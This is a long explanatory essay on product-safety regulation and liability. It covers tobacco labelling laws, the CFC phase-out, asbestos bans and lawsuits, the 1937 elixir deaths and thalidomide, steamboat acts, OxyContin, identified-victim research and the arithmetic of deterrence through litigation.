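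Several stronger proposals already existed. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, note that the companies had fought a South Dakota bill to put a skull and crossbones on every packet. *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention* reports that the first proposed federal warnings named cancer, heart disease and death, and that industry pressure removed all three. A *New York Times* editorial called the act "a shocking piece of special-interest legislation". No compulsory packet warning named lung cancer until Congress passed another law in 1984, twenty years after the FTC's proposal.

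The companies had a reasonable argument for a single national rule. A manufacturer that sells the same packet everywhere would struggle to print a different label for each state, and the act's stated purposes, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, included sparing commerce from "diverse, non-uniform, and confusing" requirements. But Congress could have achieved uniformity without a mild warning by making the FTC's wording compulsory nationwide.

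A second law, passed in 1970, followed the same pattern. It banned cigarette advertising on television and radio and slightly strengthened the warning label, but stopped states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds. *Compromise or Capitulation* argues that tobacco companies accepted such short-term setbacks to protect their long-term position. The labels also gave the companies a defence when sick smokers sued.

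Congress also excluded tobacco from general safety laws, including the Controlled Substances Act in 1970 and the Consumer Product Safety Act in 1972. The drafters overlooked an older law on hazardous household substances, and the American Public Health Association used it to petition the new Consumer Product Safety Commission to regulate cigarettes with more than 21 milligrams of tar. The commission voted not to act, but a court ordered it to. Congress changed the law before the commission could comply, as Millar, Chowdhury and Cardon recount. The 1976 bill (Ford Library, 1976) added "nor to tobacco and tobacco products" to a list of exceptions. Later that year Congress excluded tobacco from the Toxic Substances Control Act too.

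The petition shows that smokers' health had organised defenders, who could win in court. They lost in Congress, where a few words in an unrelated bill could settle the question and few voters would notice. Smokers' own opposition, as well as lobbying, could explain the loss, because many of the 70 million smokers would have resented a limit on tar. But their opposition cannot explain the bar on stronger labels, because such labels would have taken nothing away from them.

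### CFCs and the early defeat of the spray can

CFCs had the features that usually lead to a long delay. Five companies in four countries dominated world production, according to a count quoted in *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018). The largest, DuPont, had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. The expected harm, extra skin cancer and eye disease from stronger ultraviolet light, was spread over the whole population, and nobody could name a victim. Yet governments agreed to halve production in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, only 13 years after Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in a 1974 paper that CFCs destroy ozone.

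The manufacturers resisted at first, putting $3 million to $5 million into research and asking the government to wait two or three years for the results (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). DuPont estimated that American business connected with CFCs was worth more than $8 billion a year and provided 200,000 jobs. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health, much as Robert Kehoe had promised for leaded petrol.

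Spray cans were hard to defend because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants already existed and cost about the same. Shoppers gave up almost nothing by switching, so even a slight worry about the ozone layer was reason enough to do so, whereas paying for a lobbyist takes a much stronger motive. In 1975 the consumer-goods company Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed. Their decisions put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols and a dozen states considered bills. The federal ban came after demand had begun to fall.

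The American ban divided the manufacturers. European companies went on selling CFCs for spray cans, while American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market and had more factories than they needed. Their prices, adjusted for inflation, did not rise for more than a decade. Grundmann argues that this gave American companies a reason to want international limits, which would restrict their European rivals too.

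Refrigeration, air conditioning and foam were harder to change. When the EPA proposed wider controls in 1980, DuPont helped organise producers and users into the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. Public interest had faded once the spray cans were gone, as Wilson's account would predict. New scientific reports also lowered the estimate of ozone loss from 10–15 per cent to 2–4 per cent, and the Reagan administration disliked new regulation. DuPont stopped funding its work on substitutes, on which it had spent some $70 million in the late 1970s (Falkner 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). The United States added no further restrictions for about five years.

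### The ozone hole and DuPont's change of position

In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Researchers had expected a slow, slight decline, and none of their models had predicted a "hole". They did not yet know whether CFCs were the cause, and the aircraft measurements that tied the hole to chlorine came just after governments had signed the protocol. The hole nevertheless revived public concern, and EPA officials began to say that only an 85 per cent cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating.

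In June 1986 two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every assumption they tried. They recommended holding production at its current level, and in September the company announced that it supported international limits.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont also expected to make money. The common CFCs had become cheap, barely profitable commodities. Their substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill and capital to make them. But no customer would pay that price while CFCs were legal, so the new market depended on governments restricting them. CFCs were also a tiny part of the cost of the machines that used them. If a refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFC, a tenfold price rise would add $18 to its cost.

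In Wilson's scheme, the prospect of selling substitutes moved CFC regulation from entrepreneurial towards client politics. The public still benefited, but a few large producers now expected to benefit too, while millions of buyers would each pay a little more. A similar shift had happened with leaded petrol when General Motors adopted catalytic converters and needed lead-free fuel. Asbestos mining companies had no similar prospect of gaining from regulation, because they owned deposits of a mineral that nobody would need after a ban.

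DuPont's change was incomplete and only partly profitable. *Du Pont*, a case study by Greenpeace, quotes a letter of 4 March 1988 in which the company's chairman told senators that the evidence did not call for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month an international scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop producing CFCs altogether. Its plans for the new market then ran into trouble because electronics makers began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for a DuPont product, and Congress taxed CFC profits and limited some of the substitutes.

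### What historians dispute about the Montreal Protocol

The sharpest disagreement is over whether substitutes made the treaty possible or resulted from it. Jehn (2026) writes that producers changed sides only after finding alternatives. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the leading replacement, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980.

Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 likely substitutes, and comparing the counts with those for industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Few patents or articles on the substitutes appeared before 1987. Relative to the comparison group, patents then rose by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent. A second method, which weights the comparison chemicals to match the earlier trend,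 gave smaller increases of 135 and 180 per cent. Patents climbed gradually over several years, which suggests that companies had not been hiding a breakthrough, since that should have produced a jump as soon as governments signed.

Patents measure research effort and cannot show what DuPont's managers believed in 1986. The two accounts are compatible if the companies knew which molecules were promising but had not learned to make them cheaply or tested them thoroughly for toxicity. In March 1988 DuPont officials still thought alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont could support the treaty without a product ready because it expected to develop one. The first target was also modest, since users could use much less by recycling and reducing waste. Governments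 agreed to a full phase-out only in 1990, after research had begun to reduce the expected cost.

Other explanations are weaker. Some diplomats credited scientific consensus, but Grundmann points out that the most important report on long-term ozone loss appeared a year after the treaty. His earlier article, *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol* (1998), argues that neither scientific consensus nor corporate profit was a sufficient cause. Some observers suspected that DuPont wanted to replace CFCs because its patents were expiring. Company officials denied this, and patents from around 1930 would have expired decades earlier. Luck may have mattered too. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled opponents of the treaty in his own administration.

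The same company blocked controls on CFCs in 1980 and supported them in 1986, when it expected to profit from the replacement. This suggests that producers' power is not fixed. But CFCs are only one case, and so much changed in 1985 and 1986 that nobody can isolate the effect of any single change.

### The economic effect of asbestos bans

Manufacturers often predict that a ban will damage the whole economy. *Trends and the Economic Effect of Asbestos Bans and Decline in Asbestos* (Allen, Baez and colleagues, 2018) tested for such damage by comparing the change in economic growth in countries that banned asbestos with the change over the same period in countries that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between countries and of events, such as a world recession, that affected all of them. The study found that bans had no statistically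 significant effect on the growth of gross domestic product (GDP).

That result is only limited reassurance, because the method was too imprecise to detect an effect of realistic size. The main estimate was a fall in growth of 0.012, which is 1.2 percentage points if the study expressed growth as a fraction. The reported p-value of 0.302 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher. A fall of 3.5 points would mean a severe recession in many countries, which no asbestos ban could plausibly have caused. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that the method could miss realistic effects and give the example of Italy, where mining and utilities together made up only 3 per cent of GDP before the ban.

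Bans may also have seemed to do little economic damage because they came late. Taiwan set its first workplace limit for asbestos in 1981 and banned the material in 2018. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Transnational Dynamics Amid Poor Regulations*, found that economically important light industries had obstructed regulation, and that a ban became easier as those using asbestos declined. Consumption had peaked in 1983. A 1997 ban on two types of asbestos hardly changed total use, probably because factories mostly used a third type. If governments tend to wait until an industry has shrunk, a study of bans will find small losses even where an earlier ban would have been costly.

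Countries whose asbestos use peaked later gave it up faster. Britain took 25 years to cut consumption by three-quarters from its 1960 peak, while Chile took four years from its 1995 peak. Across 49 countries, a peak ten years later raised the chance of completing that cut in any given year by about half. Better substitutes could explain this, but the study did not test that explanation.

### Local losses and national votes

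Allen and colleagues also examined Quebec, where Canada's last two asbestos mines closed in 2011. They saw no fall in the province's GDP, but employment dropped from 156,000 to 147,000 in one mining region and from 226,000 to about 219,000 in the other. The rest of Quebec had no similar decline. Both regions recovered within two years. The researchers could not tell whether new industries, migration or government aid explained the recovery, and total employment does not show whether the miners found work.

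A loss too small to appear in national statistics can still decide a vote. Suppose a ban would cost 2,000 miners $50,000 each and bring 200 million people health benefits worth $5 each. The benefits would be ten times the costs, but each miner would lose 10,000 times as much as each beneficiary gained. The miners would know before the vote that they stood to lose, while the people whom the ban would save from mesothelioma decades later could not know who they were. Most of the miners would also live in a few districts, whose representatives could not safely ignore them.

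Industry forecasts can exaggerate these losses by counting every job connected with a product as lost, as if nothing would replace the product. DuPont's figure of 200,000 jobs covered many industries, most of which went on making refrigerators, foam and electronics without CFCs. But a correct national forecast would not have reassured an asbestos miner in Quebec, whose job was about to disappear.

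Governments can weaken this opposition by compensating those who lose out or giving them time. Companies that used CFCs mainly wanted a timetable that would not make their existing equipment obsolete. Developing countries objected that industrialised countries had consumed more than 80 per cent of the chemicals, and in 1990 the richer governments agreed to set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. Quebec's government announced money in 2012 to diversify the economy of its asbestos region, the year after the mines closed.

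## When visible victims bring new laws

Organised producers usually have more political influence than scattered victims, but a sudden disaster can reverse this because its victims and their families can be identified. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, widely reported harm that puts a problem on the political agenda.

A focusing event is most likely to produce a law when the deaths come close together, investigators can name the cause, the public regards the victims as blameless, and somebody in government already has a bill or plan ready. When deaths come close together, doctors notice them and newspapers report them as one story. Having a bill or plan ready matters because drafting a law can take years and public attention may last only weeks. All of these conditions were present in the United States in the autumn of 1937.

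### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a new drug that cured streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid version. The firm's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The law did not require a safety test, although medical journals had reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

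Shipments of Elixir Sulfanilamide began in early September 1937. On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported several deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the solvent as the poison. The FDA learned of the deaths three days later. Most victims were ill for one to three weeks, so their doctors could easily connect the deaths with a medicine they had just prescribed. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the toll at 71 adults and 34 children.

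The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to recover the medicine. They checked thousands of sales slips, questioned 200 salesmen and found one bottle on a victim's grave. They and other officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that Massengill had distributed. Those six gallons killed roughly 18 people per gallon, so the rest could have killed more than 4,000 if patients had taken it in the same way.

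The FDA could seize the medicine only because of its name. "Elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none, so the label was false. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the sale would have been legal. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, publicly called the charge "technical and trivial" and used it to argue for a stronger law. He pointed out that another recent drug, dinitrophenol, was still killing and blinding people. Congress had not acted on those injuries, perhaps because they were spread over several years.

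### What the deaths added to the 1938 act

A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since June 1933. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, attributes its slow progress to the presence of a food, drug or cosmetics business in almost every congressional district and to newspapers' fear of losing advertising. In five years the *New York Times* apparently put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

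Much of the bill's public support came from women's groups. The FDA helped by exhibiting dangerous and useless products that were legal to sell. Eleanor Roosevelt visited the exhibition, and a reporter with her named it the "American Chamber of Horrors", according to FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (2018).

Histories of the 1938 act usually say that the elixir deaths produced it. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) treat this as an example of a "tragedy narrative" common in studies of regulation, in which a dramatic event angers the public and politicians respond with a law. The narrative is an alternative to capture theory, which holds that industries obtain the regulation that suits them. Carpenter and Sin point out that scholars tell the same story about very different events, including a novel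 about meatpacking, the gas leak at Bhopal in India and the slow appearance of birth defects from thalidomide. An explanation that covers all of these needs to specify whether the event affected a law's chances of passing, its timing or its contents.

The elixir deaths probably sped up the final vote, but Congress would probably have passed some law without them. The FDA credits the public outcry with propelling the bill through Congress. However, the Senate had already approved a version in March 1937, seven months before the deaths. Cavers, who helped draft the original bill and admitted to being a biased judge, wrote that there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some law would pass. The dispute was over how strong the law would be.

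The disaster's effect on the law's contents is clearer. Cavers thought it could well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills, because none of them required companies to get clearance before selling a new drug. He also considered a comprehensive licensing system politically impossible. After the deaths, the bill's sponsor, Senator Royal Copeland, proposed barring companies from selling a new drug until the government had found it "not unsafe". The Senate passed the proposal without debate in May 1938, and a similar rule became part of the final act in June, within eight months of the first reported deaths.

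The industries still won on matters the disaster had not exposed. In March 1938 Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which wanted weaker penalties than the FDA's supporters had proposed. That spring, apple growers who disliked limits on pesticide residues persuaded a House committee to let any federal district court block a food or drug regulation. If general public anger had been driving Congress, these provisions should have become stricter too.

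Officials also had to use the deaths to argue for a particular remedy. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's review of Carpenter's later history of the FDA, describes how the agency's staff exploited opportunities to expand their influence. Campbell's statement in 1937 fits that description, and he was right about the gap in the law. But a fast response can lock in a crude remedy. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that Congress hastily committed drug regulation to animal tests, which often predict human reactions badly. That criticism is more persuasive for later drugs than for the elixir, since Ballentine notes that a few simple animal tests would have shown the elixir was lethal.

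### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. If taken during a few weeks of early pregnancy, it could cause phocomelia, a condition in which a baby's hands or feet grow close to the trunk. Phocomelia was so rare that most doctors had never seen a case, which made it close to a signature disease, but the drug was on sale for four years before anyone publicly identified the cause. The babies were born months after their mothers took the pills, and West Germany had no national register of birth defects that would have shown the increase.

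In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician who had been questioning the mothers of affected babies, warned Grünenthal about its drug thalidomide. A newspaper reported his suspicion on 26 November, and the company withdrew the drug the next day. Thalidomide had harmed about 10,000 children worldwide.

The rule that Congress had added after the elixir deaths largely protected American women from thalidomide. The drug's American distributor applied to the FDA in September 1960, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer. Under the 1938 act, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey repeatedly told the company that its evidence was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Early in 1961 she read a British report of nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for a long time, and she asked for evidence that it was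 safe in pregnancy. She did not know about the birth defects, but her doubts kept the drug off the market until Lenz discovered them. The company had meanwhile given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed trials, and officials later counted 17 affected children in the United States.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of high prices. By the summer of 1962, his reform bill had almost no chance of passing. In July the *Washington Post* reported how Kelsey had kept thalidomide out of the country, and Congress passed a revised bill that October. According to *The Scientist*, the new law required companies to provide evidence that their drugs worked.

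That requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The law's tighter rules for testing drugs on patients and its end to automatic approval were more relevant. A disaster can lead Congress to pass a law that is not a good answer to it. After the elixir deaths, Congress wrote a new remedy for the problem they revealed, but after thalidomide it passed much of a bill that Kefauver had designed for other problems, without his main proposals on prices.

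### Steamboats and a law without a working remedy

Boiler explosions were a highly visible hazard. On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati. About 150 of the 260 to 280 people on board were killed or missing, and newspapers across the country described the bodies in detail. Congress passed its first steamboat safety act on 7 July, 73 days later.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* attributes the act's failure to its vagueness and weak enforcement. Inspectors had to certify that boilers were safe, but Congress did not define "safe" or prescribe a test, so a boat that failed one inspector's examination might have passed another's. Another vague provision required boats to carry "suitable" lifeboats. Local judges appointed the inspectors but knew little about engines, and many people who did know about them were disqualified because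 they had money in the business.

The *Henry Clay* was racing a rival on the Hudson River in July 1852, with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, when a disaster killed at least 70 people. Carrying passengers without a licence counted as manslaughter, and a court acquitted the surviving officers, so the boat probably had a licence. If it did, an inspector had accepted two lifeboats for about 500 people.

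Congress passed a stricter act 33 days after the wreck. It specified which materials boilermakers could use, required inspectors to test boilers with water under pressure, and made pilots and engineers obtain licences. But the local inspectors still had no central agency to supervise them, and serious accidents continued. Congress overhauled the system again in 1871.

Accidents continued after the 1838 act, which shows that Congress had left much of the danger in place. Steamboat traffic was growing, though, so even more people might have died without the act. The deaths were sudden, the cause was known and the public was outraged, but inspectors still needed a precise standard and someone to check their work.

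Enforcement still matters after a danger is well known. Diethylene glycol, the solvent in the 1937 elixir, had been notorious for 85 years by 2022. Late that year, more than 300 children, mostly under five, died in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia in poisonings associated with cough syrups that contained the solvent and a related chemical, according to *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines*.

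### Victims who took the blame

Seven years before the elixir deaths, another American product poisoned far more people, but the law did not change. During Prohibition, many people drank "jake", a ginger extract sold as a medicine, because it contained alcohol. In 1930 a Boston firm sold a version containing a chemical that damaged drinkers' nerves and left them partly paralysed. Their unusual gait made them easy to recognise, and an association of victims claimed 30,000 members.

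The victims asked the federal government for compensation and got none. *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* reports that conservative neighbours, and even the victims themselves, thought the victims had ruined their own lives through irresponsibility. Two partners in the firm received fines and probation for illegally distributing alcohol and mislabelling their products, and one eventually went to prison. Prosecutors could not charge them with injuring thousands of customers.

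Comparing the elixir and jake cases cannot show whether blame explains the different responses, because the cases also differed in other ways. Many elixir victims were children with sore throats, who were harder to blame than jake drinkers. But most jake victims survived, and no reform bill was pending in Congress in 1930. Blame probably still made it harder for jake victims to find a sponsor.

Blaming users had a longer-lasting effect in the case of OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller that Purdue Pharma launched in 1996. People soon found that crushing a tablet released the whole dose at once. By 2001 police and doctors in Maine and the Appalachian states were reporting addiction and overdoses. Purdue attributed these to criminal misuse. That year its president, Richard Sackler, wrote in an email that the company should "hammer on the abusers", whom he called the culprits.

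The FDA strengthened OxyContin's warnings in 2001 but left it on sale, and Purdue did not replace the original tablet with a harder-to-crush version until 2010. American deaths involving any prescription opioid rose from about 3,400 in 1999 to about 17,000 in 2017. Many of the victims were visible, since relatives and local newspapers could name them.

Purdue's position had some factual support. Many who died had taken several drugs or had obtained the tablets without a prescription, and patients in severe pain had good reason to want the medicine. But the company had designed a tablet that was easy to crush and promoted it widely, so misuse by some customers did not absolve it. As long as officials disagreed about whether to blame the user, the dealer, the doctor or the manufacturer, each further death could lead those who blamed users to seek more arrests and those who blamed Purdue to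 seek tighter limits on the drug.

### How much an identified victim matters

People tend to give more help to a particular person than to unknown people with the same need. Psychologists call this the identified-victim effect and have offered it as a reason why disasters move people when statistics do not. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) found the effect even when participants learned nothing personal about the recipient. Participants who could share money with someone who had lost theirs gave more if the recipient had already been chosen by a draw than if the draw was still to come.

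*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports the best-known experiment. Participants could donate part of a $5 payment to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. Teaching participants about this bias reduced gifts to Rokia but did not increase gifts to the victims described by statistics.

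Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, noted that the appeal for Rokia, unlike the statistical appeal, had a photograph, a story and an explanation of how the money would help her. In one of their two experiments, 1,085 Americans read almost identical appeals about one hungry girl or girls across Kenya. The number of victims made no significant difference to participants' feelings, the amount they would donate or their support for government aid. The other experiment, with 924 people and different appeals, gave the same result.

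FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2007 study and records it as a failure. In that attempt, Maier and colleagues (2024) estimated that identifying the victim explained none of the variation in giving, with an upper limit of 0.3 per cent.

A meta-analysis cited by Hart and colleagues found that identifying a victim had a small average effect on donations, a correlation of 0.05. If donations followed a bell curve, a random person who saw an identified victim would give more than a random person who saw statistics about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Hart's experiments were too small to detect such an effect reliably, and the upper limit in the 2024 replication does not rule it out either. But journals tend to publish positive results, and when Maier and colleagues corrected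 for this, the correlation fell to 0.002, practically zero.

Whether the victim belongs to the helper's own group seems to matter more. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, tested 1,403 Americans and found that they preferred to help members of their own group, with an effect of about half a standard deviation. Hart's participants likewise supported government aid more for poor mothers in the United States than for those in Kenya, although they did not offer the American mothers significantly larger donations.

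Experiments with small hypothetical gifts are weak evidence about legislators, who also have to consider newspapers, lobbyists and the next election. Still, the experiments make it unlikely that sympathy for one named person explains much of why some laws passed faster than others. The elixir deaths also proved what the poison was and exposed a gap in the law that an existing bill could close. An individual story can even work against a new policy. Hart and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Americans supported welfare less after reading about one poor person than after reading statistics on poverty, and others in which a single victim's story led people to blame the victim. A newspaper profile of one person addicted to OxyContin could have had the same effect.

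## What lawsuits revealed, deterred and delayed

People injured by a product can sue even if they cannot get a law passed. An American court can order the manufacturer to pay damages and, well before any verdict, to hand over internal documents. This stage, called discovery, produced much of what historians now know about the makers of asbestos, cigarettes and PFAS. But most of the successful suits came decades after the exposure, because plaintiffs have to prove facts that are hard to establish when harm is thinly spread.

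### What a plaintiff has to prove

A plaintiff usually has to show that four things are more likely than not: that she was exposed to this company's product, that the product can cause her disease (general causation), that it did cause her disease (specific causation), and that the company was at fault or the product was defective.

Proving exposure means identifying the manufacturer, sometimes decades later. Doctors once gave pregnant women a drug called DES to prevent miscarriage, and some of the women's daughters developed a rare cancer around age 20. About 200 companies had made the drug, and few of these daughters could find out whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let the daughters recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. Courts mostly refused to do the same for asbestos, because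 some asbestos products were more dangerous than others.

General causation requires studies, which the manufacturer may have paid for, kept secret or never done. Specific causation is harder still, because a study describes a group and the court has to decide about one person. Some American courts use the relative risk, RR, to estimate the chance that the product caused an exposed patient's disease:

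Probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

This probability passes 50 per cent only when the product at least doubles the risk.

| Product and disease | Relative risk | Probability of causation | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary product, common disease | 1.05 | 5% | No |
| Rofecoxib at standard doses, heart disease | 1.2 | 17% | No |
| Rofecoxib at high doses, heart disease | 3.0 | 67% | Yes |
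| Cigarettes, lung cancer | 9 | 89% | Yes |

The formula is only a guide. Its result is too low if the product brings forward a disease the patient would have developed later anyway, and the average understates the case of a patient with no other risk factors.

If courts apply the rule strictly, liability jumps at a relative risk of 2. Suppose 1,000 users would have fallen ill without the product. At a relative risk of 1.9, the product causes 900 extra cases and nobody can recover damages. At 2.1, it causes 1,100 extra cases and all 2,100 patients can recover. The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed in 1984 that companies instead pay every patient a share of the damages equal to the probability that the product caused the illness, but courts have rarely adopted this approach.

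Proving fault depends on what the company knew, or should have known, when it sold the product. The best evidence is usually in the company's own files, so a plaintiff may have to sue before she can find out whether she has a good case.

### The deterrence sum

Lawsuits can prevent harm as well as compensate for it, if a company expects to pay for the injuries it causes. What matters to the company is the expected cost at the time it decides whether to sell the product:

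Expected liability today = chance of being sued × chance of losing × damages ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the annual discount rate and t is the number of years until payment. At 5 per cent a year, a payment 30 years away weighs about 23 per cent of its face value:

1 ÷ 1.05³⁰ ≈ 0.23

Suppose a product will cause $1 billion of harm in 30 years, and the company has a 40 per cent chance of being sued and a 50 per cent chance of losing:

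0.4 × 0.5 × $1 billion × 0.23 ≈ $46 million

A safer design that costs $60 million today would lose the company money, even though it prevents $1 billion of harm.

In this example, deterrence is weak mainly because the company will probably escape payment, not because it discounts future costs. If the injuries also occur in 30 years, a public official using the same discount rate would value them at about $230 million today and would still choose the safer design. The company's expected bill is only a fifth of that. Discounting weakens deterrence further when payment comes long after the injury. If people fall ill in year 15 and the company pays in year 30, the harm is valued at $481 million today, but the expected bill is still $46 million.

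Courts could in theory offset the chance that a company escapes liability by awarding five times the harm. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and the managers who chose the design may have retired by the time anyone sues. Rofecoxib caused harm without a long delay, and its manufacturer, Merck, had the money to pay damages. Merck won most of the trials, largely by disputing what had caused each heart attack, but in 2007, three years after withdrawing the drug, it agreed to pay $4.85 billion.

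### Asbestos from *Borel* to bankruptcy

Lawsuits over asbestos began long before they had much effect. In 1933 Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, settled with 11 sick workers for a total of $30,000, and their lawyer had to promise not to take part in any more such cases. Most workers could not sue their employers, because state compensation schemes gave them modest fixed payments in place of that right.

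Clarence Borel instead sued the manufacturers whose products he had handled. He had installed insulation in Texas from 1936 to 1969 and died of mesothelioma in 1970, before the trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict for his widow, with total damages of about $79,000. The same court overturned the EPA's asbestos ban 18 years later.

The judges in *Borel* made it easier for the plaintiff to prove several parts of his case. They expected a manufacturer to test its product and know it as an expert would, so a company could not plead ignorance of the danger. Nobody could tell which company's dust had made Borel ill, but the damage from asbestos accumulates, so the jury could treat every company's product as a cause. Each company was then liable for all the damages.

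Discovery in later cases turned up evidence of what the companies had known. In 1977 lawyers obtained the papers of Sumner Simpson, a former president of the asbestos manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan. He wrote in 1935 that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", and a Johns-Manville lawyer agreed. In 1936 a group of asbestos companies paid for animal experiments on the condition that they decide what to publish. These papers made it much harder to argue that the industry had learned of the danger only in the 1960s, and juries could now award punitive damages.

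Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, when it was still solvent but faced about 16,500 suits and expected many more. The filing froze the suits until the company emerged from bankruptcy in 1988, and a trust that owned much of its stock took over the claims. The trust soon ran short of money, and since 1995 it has paid no more than 10 per cent of a claim's agreed value. Without the bankruptcy, the first plaintiffs might have left nothing for people who fell ill later. But the arrangement also let the business continue while its victims received a small fraction of what they were owed.

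Other companies have tried to use bankruptcy to cap their liability. Johnson & Johnson, which faced claims that its talcum powder caused cancer, tried three times through subsidiaries, and courts rejected every attempt. By September 2026 it had reached a $5.5 billion deal over ovarian cancer claims, according to Law360's legal news log, *In re*. In 2024 the Supreme Court blocked Purdue Pharma's bankruptcy plan because it would have protected the Sackler family, who had not filed for bankruptcy themselves, from lawsuits over OxyContin.

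Litigation was also an expensive way to compensate people. A 2005 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that 730,000 people had made asbestos claims by the end of 2002 and that companies and insurers had spent $70 billion on them. Claimants received about 42 cents of each dollar, and most of the rest went to lawyers on both sides.

American asbestos use peaked in 1973, the year of the *Borel* decision, but mass litigation developed only in the late 1970s, so lawsuits probably sustained the decline rather than starting it.

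### Cigarettes and four decades of failed suits

Smokers had much stronger scientific evidence than most plaintiffs, since smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer many times over. Yet of the more than 800 suits that they and their families filed between 1954 and 1994, tobacco companies lost only two at trial, and appeals courts overturned both verdicts. The companies told juries that nobody had proved smoking caused cancer, and also that everyone knew smoking was risky and the smoker had chosen to do it.

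The companies also made each case extremely expensive. In 1988 a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote that the company had won by making the other side spend all its money. Rose Cipollone had died of lung cancer, and that year a jury awarded her husband $400,000, the first damages a jury had awarded against a cigarette maker. An appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal labelling law barred claims that cigarette advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings, but allowed fraud claims. The family dropped the case soon afterwards because their lawyers could not afford another trial.

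State governments got around these defences. In 1994 Mississippi sued the companies for the cost of treating poor patients with smoking-related diseases. The companies could not blame the state for choosing to smoke, and the state could afford a long lawsuit. That year Florida passed a law that let it use statistics to prove causation. If a product caused 50 of a state's 1,050 cases of a disease, the state could then claim for those 50 without identifying the patients.

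In November 1998 the tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, having settled with the other four separately. Equal annual payments would have been worth about $116 billion at signing, at a discount rate of 5 per cent. The companies also gave up billboard advertising and cartoon characters, and closed the Council for Tobacco Research. They immediately raised prices by 45 cents a packet, so smokers paid much of the bill. The higher price discouraged smoking, but the settlement was a weaker warning to other manufacturers because the companies could pass on the cost.

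The settlement also gave the states an interest in the companies' survival, because the annual payments depended on cigarette sales. In 2003 an Illinois judge required Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states, and more than 30 state attorneys general supported a smaller bond.

The documents may have been the most lasting gain. Minnesota's lawyers obtained millions of pages before the state settled in May 1998, and the national agreement required the companies to make their litigation documents public. The archive at the University of California, San Francisco, now holds more than 14 million documents. Gaber and colleagues note that the library that grew out of it also includes papers from the food, drug, chemical and fossil fuel industries.

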